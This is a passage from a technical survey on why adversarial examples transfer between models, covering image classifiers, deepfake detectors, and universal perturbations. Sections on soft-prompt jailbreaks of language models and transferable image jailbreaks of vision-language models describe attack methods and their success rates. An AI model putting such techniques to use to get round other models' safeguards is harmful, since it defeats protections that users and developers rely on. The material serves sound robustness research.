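*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates the size of the shared regions by counting how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model on the same image. If the loss is roughly linear, a perturbation with a share $\alpha$ of its length along the gradient raises the loss $\alpha$ times as much as one of the same length that follows the gradient exactly. At most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can each have that share. If the attacker can make perturbations five times as long as needed along the gradient, a share of 0.2 is enough, and up to 25 perpendicular directions work.

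On a small fully connected network for MNIST digits, an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations fooled the network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24, so the paper's headline figure of about 25 shared dimensions applies only to the simpler pair. The perturbations were large, with an $\ell_2$ length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel on a 0 to 1 scale.

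Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are along an adversarial direction. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap between the boundaries of two undefended networks was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the victim was adversarially trained, but a perturbation of length 5 could still cross both boundaries.

These measurements show that the regions overlap but do not explain why. The data may be one cause. Tramèr and colleagues took the average 3 and the average 7 from MNIST and moved each digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class average to the other. They computed this perturbation without a model, and the digits remained easy to read. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

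| Model | Clean digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

A perturbation that comes from the data alone can fool several kinds of model. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data and the model, such a perturbation must fool the model on some inputs. The convolutional network did not meet these conditions and was the hardest to fool.

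They then altered the same digits to stop adversarial examples from transferring. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can identify the class from the product of the two pixels, but a linear model cannot. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model and changes to the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack transferred. The dataset is artificial, but the result refutes the general claim that accurate, vulnerable models for the same task must share adversarial examples.

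### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, expressed the role of direction as a formula. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$ moves the image along the surrogate's gradient. If the victim's loss $\ell$ is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2\,\cos\theta,$$

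where $\theta$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. A white-box attacker uses the victim's own gradient, so $\theta=0$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box harm that remains after transfer. In the earlier example of two linear models whose weights agree in sign three quarters of the time, the cosine is 0.5, which is why the perturbation moved the second model's score by 0.5 instead of 1.

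The length of the victim's gradient, $\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$, does not depend on the surrogate, so a victim with small gradients is harder to fool from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss would change if the surrogate were trained on another sample of the same data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack probably exploits patterns specific to one training set.

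They tested these ideas on MNIST 8s and 9s, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits. They compared simple and complex versions of several kinds of model, where "simple" mostly means strong regularisation, a penalty that makes the model smoother. Attacks from simple surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Transferred attacks achieved a larger share of the white-box error rate when the surrogate's gradients were closer to the victim's. A second experiment, on detecting Android malware, gave broadly similar results.

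The random forests, which combine many decision trees, don't fit this account, because they have no gradients to align. Even so, small perturbations made on most other models fooled them in the digit test. One tree labelled an image "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An $\ell_2$ attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a similar threshold in each tree. This may also be why Papernot and colleagues found decision trees so easy to fool. In the malware test, the attacker changed only a few features, and the forests were much more robust.

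### Shared non-robust features

Gradient alignment leaves open why separately trained models have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models learn the same useful but fragile patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if

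$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|v\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+v)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

for some $\gamma>0$, so that it still points to the right label on average after the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test even for $\gamma=0$.

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that helps, whether or not people can see it. Two models trained on similar data will therefore probably use many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment, a design Park and colleagues later used for universal perturbations. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary classifier gave it a target label, then relabelled the image to match. A cat, for example, might be relabelled "dog", though it still looked like a cat to a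 person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, they used a fixed target for each class, so every cat became a "dog", for example. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
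|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The version with fixed targets is the stricter test. A network that learned only the visible shapes would classify clean images of cats as dogs and get almost everything wrong. The trained network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps with clean images.

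With random targets, perturbations can also contain traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to these traces. With fixed targets, the robust features point to the wrong answer, so leakage cannot explain the accuracy in that case.

To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target dataset made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this dataset, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network with that architecture. Their explanation predicts this correlation, but the comparison covers only five architectures and one surrogate.

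*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are outside the original training setting and proposes evaluating them across different training paradigms. Even if they are less useful elsewhere, they could still explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers trained in the same way.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but hardly ever fool another. To the usual loss $L(f,x',t)$ of a targeted attack on a network $f$, Nakkiran added a second term and minimised

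$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x',y),$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are ten other networks with the same architecture and $y$ is the true label. The second term rewards perturbations that leave those ten networks correct, so the attack must exploit something peculiar to $f$. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network that the attack had not used. The table gives the percentage that received the target label.

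| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Original network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6 | 52.1 |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 99.3 | 1.7 |

Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class in the list as the target. A new network trained on the non-transferring $\ell_\infty$ examples classified only 2.5% of clean images correctly and gave 75.9% the label of the next class, which means it had learned the visible shapes and ignored the perturbations. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% correctly and gave 40.4% the next label. This network clearly learned something from the perturbations, although the visible shapes still influenced it more.

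Adversarial examples can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. Nakkiran showed this by training a network to distinguish nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, but after the network had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer. The perturbations neither transfer nor help a new network to learn, as expected if they exploit only one network's quirks.

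This reply is convincing, but it supports a narrower claim than the slogan "not bugs, but features". Standard attacks find perturbations that are partly shared between networks, and a new network can learn from the shared part. Networks may share that part because of their architecture as well as their data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some architectures may be unable to learn certain non-robust features.

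### The same function through different representations

All of these explanations concern changes to the input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compared such changes with attacks on a network's internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes from the input on the way to an answer. They considered a network

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a representation of $H$ numbers and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network uses $\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde w=Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. Its output is

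$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, including every perturbed input $x+v$. A perturbation of the input therefore transfers perfectly.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the second's changes by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta=(Q^\top w)\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

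These changes are equal only if $w\cdot(Q\delta)=w\cdot\delta$, which is not true for most choices of $Q$.

For example, suppose the first network represents a picture as (2, 1) and uses only the first number as its score. The second network stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (1, 2), and uses only the second, so both scores are 2. Adding (−3, 0) to each representation lowers the first network's score to −1 but leaves the second's at 2. If the attacker instead changes the picture itself so that the first network's representation becomes (−1, 1), the second's becomes (1, −1), and both scores fall to −1.

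Gupta and colleagues then let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. The best attack on the first network under an $\ell_2$ budget points along $w$. The transfer ratio, which is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, is then

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|_2^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so $R$ is usually close to 0. Its average is exactly 0, its variance is $1/H$, and its average absolute size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. This is 8% for $H=100$ and 1.2% for $H=4{,}096$. Half the time, the attack even moves the second network's output in the opposite direction.

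Under the paper's formula, the harm falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt H$, not "exponentially" with dimension as the paper states. The probability of strong transfer does fall exponentially. For $H=4{,}096$, the paper's bound puts the probability that $|R|$ exceeds 0.1 at less than three in a billion.

The proof shows that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still not share attacks on their representations. It covers only such networks, and separately trained networks compute different functions, so it does not explain why attacks on inputs transfer between real networks.

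### Tests on image classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. Using one to seven of the networks as surrogates, they optimised a single perturbation to make 20 images from one class receive a chosen wrong label. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the surrogates but rarely on the other networks. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Using more surrogates did not improve transfer.

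The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about four times the usual 16/255, so the experiment is better evidence of how the two kinds of attack differ than of how often small pixel changes transfer.

Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts to jailbreak language models, which means making them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Each soft prompt was a list of 80 vectors inserted directly into the model in place of words. The researchers tested eight models in three groups, and the models within each group had the same representation size. The soft prompts hardly ever worked on another model in the group, although their success on the original model also varied a lot between runs.

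They then fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 closely related models. The average cosine similarity between the representations of any two was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the new model as on the original. The proof suggests this outcome, since fine-tuning had barely changed the representations.

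### Image attacks on vision-language models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large study that tried to find single images that would each jailbreak many models. The images hardly transferred. They partly worked between models with identical initial weights when one had more training or additional data, but not between a model trained in one stage and a model trained in two.

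In these models, a projector converts the image encoder's output into the kind of vector the language model uses. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the language model's real input, while an image acts more like a change to the model's internal representation. On this view, the image attacks failed to transfer because each projector represents images in its own way.

They tested this in three ways. First, they optimised strings of text on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and were apparently higher when the models shared a language model, while a shared vision encoder made little difference. Second, they compared how the models represented the same images just after the projector, and found no pair with similar representations. Third, they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language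 model, and these attacks transferred.

The third test is the best evidence that transfer fails somewhere in the encoder or projector. But the proof does not apply directly, because an image is an input to the whole model. If two vision-language models computed the same function of images, image attacks would transfer perfectly between them even if their projectors differed. So the models must respond differently to the images that failed to transfer, and the projector is a plausible source of the difference.

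Some image attacks do transfer, including the perturbed pictures that changed closed models' descriptions in 2026, although those aimed to make models misdescribe an image rather than produce harmful answers. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports image jailbreaks that transfer, and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate. This supports a conjecture in the 2024 study that the attacker had too many numbers to adjust and too few constraints.

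### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

A model that resists attacks can be a good surrogate for attacking others. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had already used robust features to improve targeted transfer in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) tested how adversarial training affects untargeted transfer. Awad and colleagues prepared standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, then selected four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a momentum attack and a budget of 16 brightness levels. The table gives the victims' average accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

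| Surrogate's training | Adversarially trained victims | Standard victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Standard | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Figures within a column are for the same victims, so differences in clean accuracy do not affect the comparison. Adversarially trained surrogates had an advantage mostly against other adversarially trained models, whose accuracy they reduced by an extra 35 percentage points, compared with 6 for standard victims. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern.

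The result is also evidence that non-robust features are not the only cause of transfer. Adversarial training discourages a model from using these features, so if they were the only cause, robust surrogates should produce examples that transfer less well. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models learn similar robust features, which become a shared weakness. The result also fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that examples from smoother surrogates transfer better.

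### Deepfake detectors and the choice of surrogate

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), Mamede, Neto and Sequeira measured how transfer depends on what the surrogate and victim have in common. They trained 60 detectors to distinguish real face images from AI-manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network designs (backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images by up to 8/255 and counted how often a victim that had classified an image as fake now classified it as real.

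The researchers used two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods, while CW-EOT searches for perturbations that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Both fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when the surrogate and victim share a characteristic, with the other relevant characteristics held fixed.

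| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Sharing a backbone matters most for transfer with AutoAttack, but sharing pretraining or training data matters more with CW-EOT. This difference between attacks may help explain why early experiments disagreed about whether a change of data or of architecture hinders transfer more. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary with random seed.

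Low averages also understate how vulnerable a victim is to an attacker with many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if at least one adversarial version of it fooled the victim, excluding surrogates with the victim's backbone or its full training data. On average, 64.48% of images were vulnerable. The attacker gets 60 or 80 versions of each image, depending on the victim, and would need feedback from the victim to know which one works. The figure is therefore an upper limit for the surrogates and attacks tested, not the success rate of a single blind attempt.

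### Which explanations predict transfer

Tramèr and colleagues had to test perturbations on the victim to measure the overlap, so it describes transfer only after the fact. Anyone with the data can compute their shift between class averages in advance, but it was weakest on the convolutional network. Similar linear directions are a reason to expect transfer in general, but they don't show which pairs of networks will have the most.

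Gradient alignment can rank surrogates before anyone runs an attack, but it requires access to both models' gradients. It therefore helps developers testing their own models but not black-box attackers, who can still follow the advice to choose a smooth surrogate. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues requires knowing only the victim's architecture, but it involves training a new network, and the supporting evidence comes from only five architectures.

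For an attacker, the most practical predictors of transfer are facts about how the victim model was built. Many developers start from public pretrained models, so an attacker may be able to guess the backbone or pretraining and choose a matching surrogate. The deepfake study supports this approach, though the best match depends on the attack.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* proposes a more general predictor, centred kernel alignment (CKA), a 0-to-1 measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. A developer would test their model using some surrogates that score above about 0.55 and others that score below about 0.35, then estimate the risk from the results. The paper reports no new experiments to validate this procedure.

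Results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that CKA would be a poor predictor of whether attacks on representations transfer. Some pairs of independently developed language models had CKA scores as high as 0.99, yet soft prompts rarely transferred between such models. Rotating a representation does not change its CKA score, but it is enough to stop these attacks from transferring. Rotation does not stop attacks on the input, so CKA may still help predict whether ordinary adversarial examples transfer.

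## Whether universal perturbations transfer better than image-specific ones

Universal perturbations could plausibly transfer better or worse than image-specific ones. A universal perturbation works on many images, so it may exploit something general that other networks share. But an attacker who fits a perturbation to a single image can choose whatever most disrupts the first network's classification of that image, so it may also have a larger effect on a second network.

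### One perturbation on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the first evidence that a single perturbation can be both universal and transferable. They computed one perturbation on each of their six ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10 brightness levels, and tested it on the other five. The table gives fooling rates on the validation images, in per cent. Each row shows one perturbation, and bold marks the result on the network used to compute it.

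| Computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | **77.8** | 73.5 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-16 | 73.1 | **78.3** | 55.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | **93.3** | 74.0 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | **93.7** | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 46.3 | **84.0** | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 45.5 | **78.9** |

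The paper singles out the VGG-19 perturbation, which fools every other network on at least 53.6% of images. The VGG-16 perturbation has a slightly higher minimum of 55.8%, while the minimums for the other four are between 39% and 46%. On average, a perturbation fools its own network on 84% of images and the other networks on 52%. Transfer rates are highest between networks of similar design, namely between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between VGG-F and CaffeNet.

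Transfer is asymmetric here too. The VGG-19 perturbation changes 53.6% of GoogLeNet's labels, while the GoogLeNet perturbation changes 39.8% of VGG-19's. The average rate across the five victims ranges from 43% for the GoogLeNet perturbation to 62% for the VGG-16 one. The average across the five surrogates varies less by victim, from 48% to 59%, so the choice of surrogate matters more in this table than the choice of victim.

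A fooling rate of 39% is hard to interpret without knowing how often noise of the same size changes a label. The 2016 paper gives a noise figure only for CaffeNet under the $\ell_2$ budget. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports a noise baseline for the same six architectures. Random values drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 changed from 8.4% of labels (VGG-19) to 12.9% (CaffeNet). Every transfer rate in the table is more than three times the noise rate for the same victim. This baseline is a little too easy to beat, because the noise has a root mean square size of about 5.8 levels, while an optimised perturbation tends to push many values to the limit of 10. Setting each value to +10 or −10 at random, with equal probability, would be a fairer control.

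The same paper reports results for perturbations computed without any photographs, from only the mean and range of the pixel values. It made them on each of six networks and tested them on all six. On average, they fooled the network they were made on for 69% of images and the other networks for 45%. The perturbation made on ResNet-152 changed 37.3% of that network's labels and 38.4% of CaffeNet's, but it was no less effective on CaffeNet mainly because it was already weak on ResNet-152.

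All the networks in these tables were trained on the same ImageNet photographs and labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that this makes transfer look more dangerous than it is, because a real attacker may know neither. They collected about two million web images, trained surrogates on some of them, and attacked ordinary ImageNet networks. When each surrogate only had to tell one class from everything else, the attacks lowered the victims' accuracy by an average of 10.7 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on the generator. These small drops suggest that the 2016 rates are optimistic for an attacker who knows nothing about how the victim was built, but they do not isolate the effect of shared data, because the surrogates also had a different task from the victims.

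None of these experiments includes image-specific perturbations, so they can't show which kind transfers better. Comparing figures across papers doesn't help much either, because the answer depends on which image-specific attack is chosen. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the ResNet-152 universal perturbation in 2016, even though the I-FGSM examples had a larger budget of 16 levels. But the best image-specific attack in the benchmark reached 98.8%.

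### A positive link in targeted attacks

In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) conclude that more universal perturbations transfer better. They start from the dominant-feature account, in which a targeted universal perturbation contains features of its target class that outweigh those of the image. If other networks trained on the same data recognise similar features, the perturbation should fool them too.

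To test this, they took 1,000 ImageNet-style images and the network DenseNet121 as the surrogate. For every image they computed two targeted perturbations, both image-specific. One came from I-FGSM. The other came from DTMI, which adds random resizing and padding of the image, blurring of the gradient, and momentum. They then added each perturbation $v_m$, made for image $x_m$ and target $t$, to all the other images and counted how often the surrogate $f$ gave the target label:

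$$U_m=\sum_{j\neq m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j+v_m)=t\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The count $U_m$ therefore measures the universality of a perturbation that was not optimised for other images. For every image, the DTMI perturbation had a higher count than the I-FGSM perturbation. Earlier work had found that DTMI also transfers better than I-FGSM in targeted attacks. From these two results, Wei and colleagues infer a positive correlation between universality and transfer.

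They built an attack called Self-Universality (SU) on this idea. An attacker may not have a large collection of images, so SU asks the perturbation to work on different parts of a single one. At each step it cuts out a random region $c(x)$ with a tenth of the picture's area, enlarges it to full size, and adds the same perturbation to the region and to the whole picture. It then takes a step to reduce

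$$J(f(x+v),t)+J(f(c(x)+v),t)-\lambda\cos\big(f_l(x+v),\,f_l(c(x)+v)\big),$$

where $J$ is the classification loss, $f_l$ is the output of an intermediate layer and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first two terms push both inputs towards the target label. The third makes the network's internal features for the two inputs more alike, which can only happen if the perturbation outweighs the differences between them.

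The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples to which the victim model assigned the target label, after 300 steps with a budget of 16 levels. The logit loss raises the target's raw score directly.

| Surrogate → victim | DTMI | DTMI with SU | DTMI, logit loss | DTMI with SU, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet121 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.4 | 45.4 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
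| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 4.1 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| DenseNet121 → ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 39.4 | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| DenseNet121 → VGG-16 | 10.6 | 32.4 | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| DenseNet121 → Inception-v3 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 10.4 |

SU also helped when VGG-16 or Inception-v3 was the surrogate, though success rates were low. SU helps only after many steps. After 20 steps, the success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet121 was 6.2% with SU and 27.1% without it.

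The method works, but its success is weak evidence for the claim that inspired it. Averaged over the four surrogates, DTMI scored 9.8%. Adding the cropped regions raised this to 10.9%, and then adding the feature term raised it to 15.6%. The cropped regions promote universality most directly, because the perturbation must reach its target on more varied content, and they contributed about a fifth of the gain. Cropping is also an input transformation, and attacks that use input transformations improve transfer even when they are not designed for universality. The count $U_m$ compares only I-FGSM with DTMI, so it does not show whether SU perturbations work on more images than DTMI ones.

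### A negative result with universality imposed

Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation directly, using PGD for both with the same target classes and the same $\ell_2$ budget of 6.0 on a 0 to 1 scale. The only technical difference was that PGD minimised the average loss over many images for a universal perturbation and the loss on one image for an image-specific one. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on their ten-class version of ImageNet. The victims were a second ResNet-18, trained from different random weights, and a VGG-16.

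They measured how often each victim gave the target label. To make the comparison fair, they left out images that already belonged to the target class and any perturbed images that had failed to fool the surrogate. Image-specific perturbations transferred much better to both victims for all ten target classes.

The filtering probably helped the universal perturbations. At this budget, an image-specific perturbation fools the surrogate on practically every image, so the filter removes almost none. A universal perturbation fools it on only some images, and those are likely to be the ones that are easy to make any network misclassify. The gap would probably be even larger over all images.

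Their version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment suggests a reason for the difference. New networks trained with image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, but those trained with universal ones reached only 23.2%, and accuracy mostly fell as each perturbation was shared by more images. If perturbations transfer because networks share useful but fragile patterns, universal ones should transfer less, since they appear to contain less of those patterns. The gap also appeared in other settings, at 78.7% against 26.5% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 64.3% against 23.3% on CIFAR-10.

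An accuracy of 23% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and visible features that leak into the perturbations could explain some of it. Park and colleagues tested this by choosing each new label so that relying on the visible features would give a wrong answer. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, which is still above 10%, so universal perturbations contain some fragile patterns that help classify normal images, but few.

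They also tested whether the decline occurs only because the images share a budget. If a perturbation made for two images were two half-sized perturbations added together, single-image perturbations with half the budget should do about as badly. These half-budget perturbations gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for full-budget perturbations made for pairs of images. Fitting several images at once therefore seems to change what the perturbation contains, not just how much of the budget each image gets.

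### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies vary different things, which is clear when their attacks are grouped by the number of images and by whether the attack randomly transforms them.

| | Images unchanged | Images randomly transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one image | I-FGSM in Wei and colleagues, image-specific PGD in Park and colleagues | DTMI in Wei and colleagues |
| Fitted to many images | universal PGD in Park and colleagues | neither study |

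Wei and colleagues compare the two cells in the top row. Random resizing and padding force a perturbation to work on many versions of one picture, which could make it work better on other pictures and also on other networks. Universality and transferability would then increase together without either causing the other. DTMI's momentum and gradient blurring also affect transfer, which makes the cause harder to isolate, and the correlation is effectively based on two methods.

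Park and colleagues compare the two cells in the left column, using no image transformations when computing universal perturbations. They show that requiring a perturbation to work on many images lowers its transfer when everything else stays the same. This is consistent with the other result, because a better attack may make a perturbation for one image more universal as a side effect, and that perturbation may still transfer less once the attacker requires it to work on every image.

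The two studies also used different settings. An $\ell_2$ length of 6.0 spread over a 224 by 224 image amounts to about 4 brightness levels per value, while Wei and colleagues allowed up to 16. One study used ten broad classes and the other a thousand narrow ones. Neither tested untargeted attacks.

Measuring the transfer rate in all four cells, with the same surrogate, victims, target labels, budget and number of steps, would settle the question. If universality itself helps, the rate should rise from the top row to the bottom one in both columns. If random transformations are the common cause, the rate should rise from left to right but not from top to bottom. A test that takes less computation needs only the perturbations that Wei and colleagues already had. If their claim is right, then among the 1,000 made with I-FGSM alone, those that worked on more of the other images should also have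 transferred more often.

Such an experiment would also need to distinguish whether a perturbation fools the victim from how much of its effect on the surrogate carries over, since "transfers better" could mean either. Suppose a network gives an image the target label once its score for that label has risen by 2.5. An image-specific perturbation raises the surrogate's score by 10, and 30% of this carries over, so the victim's score rises by 3. A universal perturbation of the same size raises the surrogate's score by only 4, but 60% carries over, so the victim's score rises by 2.4. Only the image-specific perturbation fools the victim, although the universal one keeps twice the share of its effect. Researchers could tell the two meanings apart by comparing perturbations of equal size and, separately, perturbations with an equal effect on the surrogate.

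In an appendix, Park and colleagues report that perturbations computed over many transformed copies of a single image were less transferable than perturbations computed over different images. More variety may therefore help transfer among perturbations that have to work on many inputs, so the relation between universality and transfer may not run in a single direction. But Park and colleagues give no figures, and they may mean transfer to other images, not to other networks.

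For targeted attacks at an equal budget, the controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the correlation, and it suggests that image-specific perturbations transfer better. The question is still open for untargeted attacks.

### Building both properties into one perturbation

The simplest way to make a universal perturbation that also transfers between networks is to optimise it over several networks as well as many images. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports that universal perturbations trained to fool VGG-16 and VGG-19 together transferred better than those trained on a single network.

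Training against several networks at once can also make perturbations less effective against one of them. On CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis trained a generator jointly against VGG-19, ResNet-101 and DenseNet. Its perturbations gave VGG-19 an error rate of 49.9%, compared with 66.6% for perturbations made on VGG-19 alone. Even perturbations made only on ResNet-101 or only on DenseNet did slightly better against VGG-19, at 51.4% and 54.3%. On the other two networks, joint training lowered the error rate by less than a percentage point. Because the generator was trained against all three networks, this experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new one.

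An attacker with only one surrogate can target features that different networks share. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, compared the average feature maps of VGG-16 with those of other networks, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. Between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the index was 0.57 at the first layer and 0.01 by the fifth. They therefore trained a generator both to cause misclassification and to overexcite the first layer. Perturbations made this way on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 about 12 percentage points more often than the best earlier ones. The first-layer term alone fooled the surrogates on only 7% of images, so it is useful only as a supplement.

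Huang and colleagues took the use of many surrogates much further with X-Transfer, the attack for which they coined "super transferability". The surrogates are CLIP image encoders, drawn from a pool of 16, 32 or 64. The attack looks for one perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, that makes each encoder's representation of a perturbed image as different as possible from its representation of the clean image. Computing gradients for 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so each step uses only the few with the highest scores on

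$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between encoder $i$'s clean and perturbed representations, so it is high for encoders that are hard to fool. $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices. Suppose $n$ is 100. A hard-to-fool encoder with $R=0.8$ and 50 past choices scores 0.8 + 0.43 = 1.23, while an easier one with $R=0.3$ and 5 past choices scores 0.3 + 1.36 = 1.66. The attack chooses the easier encoder first and returns to the harder one when the counts have evened out.

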